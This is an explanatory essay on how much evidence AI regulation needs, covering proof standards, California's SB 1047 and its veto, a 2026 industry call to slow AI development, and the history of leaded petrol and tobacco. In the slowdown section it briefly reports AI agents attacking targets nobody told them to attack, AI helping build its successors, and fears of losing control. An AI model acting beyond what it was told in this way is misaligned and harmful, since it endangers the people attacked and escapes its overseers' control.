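# How much proof AI regulation needs: evidence-based policy, precaution and catastrophic risk

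## Evidence, precaution and the standard of proof

Legislators sometimes have to vote on a rule for a new technology that many experts fear could cause a disaster, even though no such disaster has happened and nobody can reliably estimate the chance of one. Governments have faced versions of this choice with chemicals and nuclear power, and they now face it with artificial intelligence (AI). The dispute over AI is about catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass deaths, very large economic loss or worse. Opponents of strict rules tend to argue that the evidence is too weak, while supporters tend to argue that decisive evidence may arrive only with the disaster.

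California's legislators were in roughly this position in 2025. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised them on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested the study in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047. The researchers warned that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm, but added that experts disagree on how probable this is. To decide how to vote, a legislator who accepts both statements still needs a view on how much evidence a given rule requires and who has to supply it.

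### From medicine to government

Evidence-based policy is the view that public measures should rest on systematic research into problems and remedies. The idea came from medicine. In 1972 the Scottish doctor Archie Cochrane complained that many practices doctors believed in had no support from randomised controlled trials, as *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article* recounts. Researchers in these trials randomly choose which patients get a treatment, then compare the groups. Random assignment tends to spread healthier and younger patients evenly between the groups, so a large difference at the end probably comes from the treatment.

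Gordon Guyatt, of McMaster University in Canada, first used the term "evidence-based medicine" in 1991. A year later, a working group under David Sackett and Guyatt published its programme. *The need for a rationalist turn in evidence‐based medicine* quotes the group's statement that the new approach "de‐emphasizes intuition, unsystematic clinical experience, and pathophysiologic rationale" as sufficient grounds for a decision. Pathophysiologic rationale means reasoning from how the body works to what a drug ought to do. Such reasoning can be persuasive but wrong, and the group wanted doctors to check it against results in patients.

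Medicine also ranks its evidence. In 1979 a Canadian task force on health examinations classed randomised trials as good evidence, studies that compare groups without assigning people to them as fair, and expert opinion as poor. The class determined the strength of a recommendation. The GRADE Working Group reviewed such schemes in *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* and found this one easy to use but too simple. It left unclear whether a small, badly designed trial still counted as good evidence, or what to do if two trials conflicted. Current rankings put systematic reviews of several high-quality trials at the top. They still include observational studies where, as *Biostatistics for Evidence‐Based Medicine* notes, randomising would be impractical or unethical.

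Governments adopted the language of evidence-based policy. Under the US Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, which President Trump signed in 2019, federal agencies must draw up plans for building evidence, share non-sensitive data with researchers and appoint an officer to oversee evaluation. In 2021 a memorandum from the Biden administration committed agencies to "make evidence-based decisions guided by the best available science and data" (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026). Both administrations left open which evidence counts, and fields differ on that. Health officials look mainly to trials and observational data, while economic officials routinely act on forecasts from theoretical models.

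### Harms without a precedent

A randomised trial needs many separate units to assign and an outcome that occurs often enough to count. A society-wide disaster can't be studied this way because there is only one society, which leaves no comparison group, and there are no past events to count. No ethics board would let researchers expose half a population to a suspected catastrophe either. Observational studies, the usual fallback, also need past cases. Researchers can run trials on single links in the chain of events leading to a disaster, such as whether an AI model helps novices with laboratory work. For the whole chain, they rely on expert opinion and reasoning from mechanism, the kinds of evidence that the founders of evidence-based medicine trusted least.

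A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times successfully before it was lost on its tenth launch in 1986. Those successes were one reason that safety warnings went unheeded. But they proved little, because a craft with a one-in-ten chance of loss on every flight would still get through nine flights in a row about 39% of the time.

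Bommasani and colleagues respond that evidence should also include historical comparisons, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. That is true, but the example favours their case. The prediction about the bomb rests on well-tested physics, whereas they themselves call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature.

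The ozone layer and global warming look like closer comparisons. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who say that in both cases scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and that the prediction led people to look for it. The theory implied that something measurable would appear before the worst harm did. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far AI offers early measurements of that kind.

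The best-known response to missing evidence is the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of full scientific certainty is not a sufficient reason to delay preventing serious harm. It grew out of German environmental law in the 1970s, and its versions vary considerably in strictness. Mild versions exclude only this one argument for delay, so a legislator who accepts one can still reject a rule because it costs too much, would not work, or addresses a far-fetched danger.

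In that form, the principle is more compatible with evidence-based policy than the public debate suggests. In their much-quoted 1996 definition of evidence-based medicine, Sackett and colleagues asked doctors for "the conscientious, explicit and judicious use of current best evidence". That evidence may be poor. A doctor whose patient has a disease that nobody has studied must still decide what to do, and a decision not to treat needs justification too.

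### Burden of proof and standard of proof

Lawyers distinguish the burden of proof from the standard of proof, but people who argue about whether the evidence is "enough" often confuse them. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the matter is not proved. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for that side to meet its burden.

Suppose a farmer sues a factory for poisoning a well. The farmer makes the claim and so carries the burden of proof. In a civil court the standard is that the claim is more likely true than not, so if the judge is 70% sure that the factory did it, the farmer wins. Now suppose a prosecutor charges the factory's owner with a crime over the same well, on the same evidence. The accuser again carries the burden, but the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, and 70% falls so far short of it that the owner is acquitted.

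When evidence is thin, who bears the burden of proof can decide a case almost by itself, even if the standard of proof stays the same. If somebody has filled in the well, the samples are lost, and the judge cannot tell which account is more likely, the farmer loses under the ordinary rule. If the law instead required the factory to show that its waste was harmless, the factory would lose on the same lack of evidence. It therefore matters greatly whether a government must show that an AI model is dangerous or a developer must show that it is safe.

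Legal standards of proof also rise with the severity of the state's action against a person. In the United States, police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause to make an arrest, while prosecutors need proof beyond a reasonable doubt to win a conviction. By the same logic, the evidence that justifies making a company file a safety report need not be strong enough to justify banning its product.

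The comparison with courts is imperfect because a court asks whether something happened, while a legislator dealing with a future disaster asks how likely it is. "Proof of harm" can therefore mean proof that the disaster will happen or proof that it has a certain chance of happening. An engineer might prove beyond reasonable doubt that a bridge has a 2% chance of collapsing this year. That evidence would fall far short of proving that the bridge will collapse, but most people would consider a 2% chance enough to close it. The case for a rule depends on whether the probability of harm exceeds the decision threshold, the level above which the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

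No engineer can supply a figure like the 2% for AI, because much of the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance rather than chance. Unlike a gambler rolling a fair die, a legislator who hears of a possible AI catastrophe does not know the odds.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Whatever the legislator does may turn out to be a mistake, and the mistake can take either of two forms.

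| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The government regulates** | Less harm, if the rule works | False alarm: people bear the cost of the rule for nothing |
| **The government does not regulate** | Missed danger: the harm arrives unchecked | No harm and no cost |

Criminal courts also risk two kinds of mistake, convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. They set a high standard of proof because they consider convicting the innocent much worse. In regulation, raising the standard without better evidence means fewer false alarms but more missed dangers, and lowering it does the reverse. Only better evidence can reduce both. Anyone who asks for strong proof before a rule is therefore also expressing a preference about which mistake to risk. That preference may be reasonable, but science cannot establish it.

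A missed danger is also easier to recognise afterwards than a false alarm, because everyone can see the harm. If a government regulates and no harm follows, the record may never show whether the danger was unreal or the rule worked. The losses from a false alarm are hard to see too, since they include products that nobody built. Legislators therefore can't count on learning from experience where they should have set the standard of proof, and after a catastrophe the lesson would come too late to be of much use.

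### The evidence dilemma

The capabilities of AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to gather and assess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt useless or even harmful measures and get stuck with them, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

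The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025, took over the phrase in its first report and put the second half more starkly: by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to decide. (The agreement is less independent than it looks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first group and co-chairs the second.)

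The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. Major laws usually take years. If a bill needs two years from first draft to coming into force and the trend holds, that length will have grown between 11-fold and 64-fold. A risk assessment from the start of the process would describe systems very unlike the ones the law will govern.

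Regulating early and waiting for more evidence both carry risks. Some early AI rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to get better results by using more computing power when a model answers a question, and Bengio and colleagues note that this may undermine such thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues use the internet to illustrate the risk of waiting. Researchers were pressing for better computer security by the mid-1970s, but policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time. In 1988 a graduate student released a self-copying program that infected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses remained even after that scandal, and they were very hard to remove by the time the network became commercial.

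Neither example proves much. A legislature can amend a threshold, and the internet flourished despite its flaws, perhaps partly because nobody had burdened it with early regulation.

The dilemma is also less rigid than its name implies. It is most severe for risks that would come from future capabilities, where the evidence consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Bengio and colleagues already find robust evidence for other risks, such as harm from AI-generated media. Some of the missing evidence also exists, but the government lacks access to it because developers often do not publish how their models did on internal tests.

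Casper and colleagues argue that ignorance may be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, which limit what developers may build or release, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which govern how developers work and can require them to test, document or report. If they are right, regulating early is sometimes a way to gather evidence.

A legislator who has to vote despite uncertain evidence can first compare the harm of adopting an unnecessary rule with the harm of failing to adopt a necessary one. That comparison determines how precisely the legislator needs to estimate the probability of disaster. If a rule would be worth having at a 0.1% chance of disaster and every credible estimate is above 1%, disagreement about the exact figure can't change the vote.

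1. Ask what the call for more evidence is a call for: which fact is missing, what study could supply it, and how long that would take.
2. Decide who must prove what, and who loses if the question stays open.
3. Work out what a false alarm and a missed danger would each cost under the rule proposed, and set the decision threshold from those costs.
4. Estimate how likely the harm is, with methods that suit an event with no record, and weigh the evidence now available on AI.
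5. Choose a rule that this evidence can support. It may be a process rule for the present, together with an if-then commitment: a stronger measure, agreed in advance, that takes effect when specified evidence appears.

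## Why opponents of AI rules ask for more evidence

Opponents of California's SB 1047 kept asking for better evidence in 2024, but they meant different things by it, so answering one opponent's objection might not answer another's. Some doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe at all, while others doubted that anyone could test for the danger. The governor who vetoed the bill wrote that the threats were real and that he wanted a better-informed rule.

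### What the bill would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, or SB 1047, in February 2024. At the end of August, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9. The bill covered very few companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed its main duties on developers who used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, at a computing cost above $100 million, and on those who spent more than $10 million on substantial further training of such a model.

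These developers had to guard against "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too.

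Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety plan with trade secrets blacked out. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Nearly all of this was process regulation, and the main substantive rule banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

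The legislature found only that, without proper human control, future AI "may also have the potential" to create new threats, including weapons of mass destruction. It did not claim to have proof that a disaster was coming. Each developer would have had to look for evidence about its own model. If the Attorney General sued, the state would ordinarily have had to prove that the developer broke the rules. The fine for a first violation that caused harm, or an imminent threat to public safety, could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or about $10 million for a model just over the $100 million line, plus any damages.

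### The letters from Congress

The best-known objection about evidence came from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives. In a letter to Wiener of 7 August 2024, she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models lead to mass casualties or the creation of dangerous weapons, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

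Lofgren also wrote that there were not yet any standardised evaluations developers could use to confirm that a model was capable of critical harm, and that the federal guidance companies were supposed to follow did not exist. The objection about tests would hold even if legislators knew for certain that some models could help build weapons, because the law would still rely on tests nobody had validated.

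Four days later Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered both points. On the danger, he cited national security experts who thought models were close to being dangerously good at helping to build biological weapons. He quoted the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected models to be able to create new pathogens soon, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, had both named such weapons as a potential threat from their own models. These expert judgements and predictions are evidence, but of a kind that medicine's rankings place near the bottom. On the tests, Wiener pointed to draft guidance that the federal standards institute, NIST, had just issued. He wrote that if legislators wait for fully clear standards, "the result will be to never enact any legislation at all".

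He more easily answered the charge that the bill ignored present harms, because he could list nine other bills before the same legislature on deepfakes, discrimination and the labelling of AI content.

Lofgren and seven other California members of the House then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August that the bill offered "very little public safety benefit", as GovTech reported. After the Assembly amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that there was still "a lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law". In the same letter, though, they praised the bill's new public reporting requirements, which would have supplied some evidence, because these would shed light on frontier systems and "their true risks".

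Legislators had also heard from experts on the other side. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opened with a warning from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who said that losing control of AI could result in human extinction.

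### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener about the danger. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that he disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve. He objected to the bill's design because it selected models by cost and computing power, although smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it was a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

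That last phrase is unclear, but it seems to mean a study of what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing. Newsom did not say what result would have led him to sign. Stronger evidence of danger would not have resolved his objection about small models, and might have justified a wider bill. In a statement on the California Senate District 11 website, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he denied that it lacked an empirical basis.

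Newsom did order the missing study. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers would help him develop "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks. The result was the 2025 California report discussed at the beginning.

### Six claims behind one phrase

People who say there is "not enough evidence" for a rule may be making any of six claims. Different facts are relevant to each, and facts alone would not settle the last.

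| The claim | What would answer it |
| --- | --- |
| The harm is not real. | A demonstration that a model can carry out the dangerous steps, or an incident in which one did |
| The harm is real, but AI adds little to it. | A comparison of what people can do with the AI system and without it |
| Nobody knows how likely the harm is. | A forecasting method with a record on similar events, or a tested theory of how the harm would come about |
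| The rule would not work. | Trials of the tests and safeguards on which the rule relies |
| The rule would cost more than it saves. | Data on compliance costs, withheld products and departing firms, set against an estimate of the harm prevented |
| The state may not restrict people on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. | An explanation of the risk that a fair-minded sceptic would have to accept |

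### Doubts about the danger

Few critics of SB 1047 denied the danger outright. The signatories of the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) came close by treating the harms as theoretical and the bill's costs as real. The critics' side has a serious argument. A chatbot's answer leads to a mass-casualty attack only if a long series of further steps succeeds, and in 2024 nobody had seen a model guide an amateur through them. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter whose author supports regulation, conceded this after the veto. It argued that people should hope never to see such evidence, and should therefore look for dangerous capabilities before anyone has used them.

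That kind of evidence has since appeared for cyberattacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model showed that frontier models pose "very real risks to cybersecurity". He expects biological risks to follow soon, but that is still a prediction.

People who ask for demonstrated harm can apparently still disagree about which harms have been demonstrated. Lofgren named discrimination as a harm with ample evidence behind it, but Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then a senior adviser at a Stanford University centre, who called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem that really doesn't exist".

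Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a subtler case in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He accepts that AI may carry risks, but focuses on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology. In the passage that Casper and colleagues quote, he would change the current rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". This reasoning is sound within limits. Hacking and terrorism are already crimes, and a rule for chatbots won't prevent a poisoning if the poisoner can get the same recipe from a library.

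SB 1047 already contained a version of this test. Harm did not count as critical if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, or if the model had not materially contributed to it. If regulators compare each new model only with the one before, each increase in risk can look small even as the total grows large. The bill addressed this problem by defining "elsewhere" as sources other than a covered model, so a frontier developer could not excuse its model by pointing to a rival's.

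Casado's real disagreement with the bill is therefore about timing. He wants the marginal risks understood before a law passes, while Wiener wanted a law that made developers investigate them. Casper and colleagues point out that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be somewhat speculative, so Casado's condition could stay unmet however much research people do. His condition would be more useful if he had said how much understanding is enough.

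The complaint that nobody knows the probability belongs above all to two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) they call the whole idea of estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI "not meaningful", because there is no past data with which to check the estimates. Their criticism of the forecasts themselves is detailed and in large part persuasive. What follows from it for policy is less clear. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, and they add that such restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader replied beneath the essay that uncertainty cuts both ways. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. (Narayanan and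 Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay.)

Another reader argued that both sides face a difficulty, because legislators need to know how much a particular rule would change the probability of disaster, and they can't learn that from a single estimate of the probability. A 1% risk that a cheap law could halve is a better reason to legislate than a 5% risk that no law can reduce.

### Doubts about the rule

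Seventeen researchers, including Narayanan and Li, set out the most careful version of the evidence-based position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). Rishi Bommasani was its first author, as he later was for the California report. The researchers' central claim, which Casper and colleagues quote, is that "if policymakers pursue highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. That leaves room for a lower standard where a rule commits the government to little. Someone with this view could accept SB 1047's reporting duties and still want stronger evidence for its ban on risky releases.

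The researchers also proposed four milestones:

1. a classification of the ways in which AI could cause harm;
2. research on the marginal risk in each category;
3. a classification of possible policies;
4. a "blueprint" that matches policies to conditions that may arise in society.

Casper and colleagues find these milestones easy to agree with but "unworkably vague". A large catalogue of AI risks already existed when the article came out, and they ask what would meet the first milestone if that catalogue does not. Transformer was kinder about the blueprint, which looked very much like a set of if-then commitments. A sceptic who thinks the specified evidence will never appear should expect such commitments to require only planning and testing. Transformer read SB 1047 as a law of roughly this type, since developers had to write safety plans and follow them but could largely choose the contents.

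Lofgren and Eshoo gave the fullest argument that the rule would fail. They said that tests for dangerous capabilities were immature and that researchers did not agree on definitions. They also argued that a state law would not stop a developer elsewhere from openly releasing a model that Californians could download. They preferred federal control of the physical materials and equipment needed to make weapons.

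Controlling materials is a good idea, and a government can do it without settling any argument about AI. But it would do nothing about a cyberattack on a power grid, one of the harms the bill named, because the attacker needs no special materials. On jurisdiction, Wiener answered that the bill applied to any company that did business in California, wherever it built its models. That would cover most large American developers but very little AI development in China.

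Newsom's worry about a false sense of security is harder to dismiss. If a weak test clears a dangerous model, the public may be worse off than with no test, because people will trust the result. The only way to address this worry is to check the tests, for instance by seeing whether models that passed later turned out to have the capability being tested. Newsom also complained about computing thresholds. Casper and colleagues admit that cost and computing power are poor proxies for danger, but argue that the error matters little for process rules, where a wrong classification leads only to some unnecessary paperwork. They also think there may be no other workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well. Their defence is weaker for the ban on risky releases, which used the same threshold.

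Business groups focused mainly on cost. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that the bill was "demanding unrealistic guarantees" and imposing liability "regardless of culpability". That description does not fit the text well, because the central duty was to take reasonable care. Still, in a field with few settled practices, a company can't know in advance what a court will consider reasonable, and that uncertainty adds to its legal fees.

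Lofgren's concern about open models, which anyone can download and modify, had more support in the text. A developer's duties, including reasonable care, extended to copies of its model that other people had modified, unless they had spent more than $10 million on further training. She feared that companies would stop releasing open models, on which many smaller firms depend, and cited Meta's recent decision to keep some advanced models out of Europe because of the rules there. Her objection to the shutdown requirement was weaker, because the requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control.

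Wiener replied that people had also predicted an exodus of companies when California passed its privacy law, and that it had not happened. Neither he nor his opponents estimated what the bill would cost or how much harm it might prevent, so the opponents' claim that its costs exceeded its benefits was as speculative as the catastrophes they dismissed.

### Beliefs that reasonable people can reject

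Narayanan and Kapoor make another argument that would still apply after a good deal of new research. They write that a liberal democracy should not restrict anyone's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Unlike a private company, which may act on a hunch, a government that forbids something owes an explanation to the people who lose by it. AI rules also burden some people more than others. For example, someone whose business depends on open models would have to give them up because of a risk that many experts consider remote.

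Some opponents of AI rules contrast forecasts of AI catastrophe with forecasts of asteroid impacts. No large asteroid has hit the earth in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of big ones. A sceptic can check the calculation. They argue that someone forecasting an AI catastrophe has only intuitions, and a sceptic is entitled to different ones. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, and consider it less important to ask whether forecasters might also be underestimating the danger.

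The principle is a good argument against bans. It protects people from officials who act on private conviction, and it would apply equally to a government that wanted to halt AI research for religious reasons. It is a weaker argument against all AI rules. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and a duty to report safety incidents could well be one of them.

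Another difficulty is whose freedom counts. A catastrophe would harm many people who never agreed to run the risk and who can reasonably reject the belief that AI is safe. A government that does nothing leaves them exposed because of a belief they do not share. Opponents of rules can reply that the state bears more responsibility for what it forbids than for what it allows. Many people find that plausible, but it is a moral position that experiments on AI models cannot confirm.

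### Who benefits from the demand

Some reasons for asking for more evidence are not financial. Lofgren and Eshoo feared that the bill would keep the largest AI companies dominant, because the few firms that had to comply would have a strong incentive to influence the regulator. They also thought that secrecy made AI less safe. Scientists who have seen confident predictions fail may simply want stronger evidence before they accept new ones.

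Some opponents also have commercial reasons to ask for more evidence. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. The groups behind the Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) included NetChoice and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent technology businesses. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 article had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded technology companies. The seventeen later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not say which. Li was one of the five. According to Fortune (2024), she had publicly opposed SB 1047 and her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million when Newsom chose her to lead the work on new guardrails.

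None of this makes the arguments wrong. The merit of Casado's point about marginal risk doesn't depend on who makes it, and anyone can check whether it holds. Motive matters more when a reader has to take someone's word. If a company reports that its own tests found nothing alarming, outsiders usually can't repeat them, and the company's interest in the result is a good reason to want an independent check. The histories of tobacco and climate policy are reasons for the same caution about industries that ask for more research.

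Supporters of regulation have interests too. In June 2026 Amodei proposed giving the government legal power to block dangerous AI releases. SB 1047 would not have let any agency block a release in advance. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

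### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

Three months later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted his view that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time well.

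Amodei presented this as a response to new evidence. According to Ball's summary of the essay in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), Amodei considers the 2023 calls for a pause premature because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents. He changed his mind because AI systems across the industry had begun to help build their successors, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Critics can dispute how much these developments show, but Amodei held off on a costly measure until there were observations to support it, as the evidence-based camp asks. One weakness is that the companies themselves hold much of the evidence. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's staff decide what goes into its risk reports, and he committed the company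 to letting outside evaluators in.

According to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the same day. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, agreed too. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter asking the US government to create the means to pace AI development.

President Trump rejected the idea of an AI slowdown on 13 September. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins". Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Trump's allies described the warnings as overblown or self-serving,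 and Congress remained divided (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Trump had dinner with Amodei later that month and still opposed a slowdown (Kitson, 2026, *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*).

Trump denied that the harm would happen and claimed that a slower United States would lose to China, rather than asking for more research. Neither Lofgren's request for better tests nor Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasting would have persuaded him, since he seemed quite sure of his own forecast. His claim about China depends on a different kind of fact: how large the American lead is, how much of it a slowdown would use up, and whether China would slow down as well.

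The dispute also makes it hard to describe the demand for proof as the position of "the AI industry", which was never quite accurate. Altman had recommended government licensing to the US Senate in 2023, as Wiener pointed out to Lofgren, and licensing would have been stricter than SB 1047. But much of the organised opposition in 2024 came from technology groups, and Google thanked California's governor for vetoing the bill. By September 2026 the heads of three leading developers wanted to go slower, and the White House disagreed with them.

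Their agreement is some evidence that the danger is real, because they know their systems better than outsiders do and are asking for limits on their own business. The strength of that evidence depends on what they stand to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing down. Self-interest explains Amodei's position better than Altman's, since a company that is behind has less reason to preserve the current ranking. Both might still gain if slower progress made it harder for newcomers to compete. Karpf concludes that the industry should not set its own pace, and one can accept that without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

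In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the appeal into principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Someone who thinks the evidence of catastrophe is weak could still support the first three, which would produce more evidence. The speed limit and the slower pace need a stronger case, because they would delay useful products whether or not the danger is real.

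## How to tell a sound request for evidence from delay

In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on cigarettes without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In 2024 Lofgren and other members of Congress complained about SB 1047's "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". Casper and colleagues print all three with the subject removed and invite readers to guess which one is about AI, which is hard to do.

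People who want to stall a rule use the same phrases as people who want better evidence, so the phrases don't help much in telling them apart. What they did to get the evidence is a better guide, and historians know a good deal about that for several older disputes.

### Leaded petrol

Chemists at General Motors found in 1921 that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from "knocking", or igniting their fuel too early. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The first warning came a year earlier, when a chemist told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger at street level on busy roads, as Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. When the Surgeon General asked General Motors about the danger, its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, answered that the company had given the matter "very serious consideration", though it had no experimental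 data. He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the additive on animals. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to make the additive, received the drafts for "comments, criticism and approval". In the autumn of 1924 five workers at a plant in New Jersey died within about a week, and 35 more had severe neurological symptoms. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau published a report that found no risk to the public.

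In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol. Robert Kehoe, a doctor and consultant to Ethyl, promised that the company would stop selling it at once if anyone showed "an actual hazard". But he said nobody should discard such a useful product "on the basis of opinion". *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) traces decades of inaction to this rule. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted at the same meeting that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the government noticed.

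Kehoe's demand was not absurd in 1925, because the public health experts had little evidence about ordinary drivers and pedestrians. A committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. In January 1926 they reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban at that time. They added that wider use and longer exposure might change the answer, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

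It did lapse. On Kehoe's advice, the Public Health Service left further studies to the industry, which paid for all research on the additive over the next 40 years. Kehoe, who ran the main laboratory, was still telling a Senate hearing in 1966 that there was no evidence of a public danger, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Quote*, part of a collection of industry statements against regulation. Independent scientists showed in the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution.

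Kehoe's request for data turned into delay in 1926, when the people who had asked for the data arranged to be the only ones collecting it. Kovarik (2005), in *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster*, puts leaded fuel at 90% of US petrol between 1930 and 1976, so Henderson was right about its spread. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal court let the government restrict leaded fuel without proof of actual harm. America and Europe phased it out 50 to 70 years after Henderson's warning, and the lead in children's blood then fell quickly.

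### Tobacco

In 1954 six cigarette manufacturers created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* describes the strategy as paying for endless research instead of acting. Three years later, after a review of 18 studies, Surgeon General Leroy Burney called excessive smoking "one of the causative factors in lung cancer". The ABA Journal's *July 12, 1957, Surgeon General Links Smoking and Lung Cancer* reports that the committee denounced the finding, and epidemiology in general, as a manipulation of statistics.

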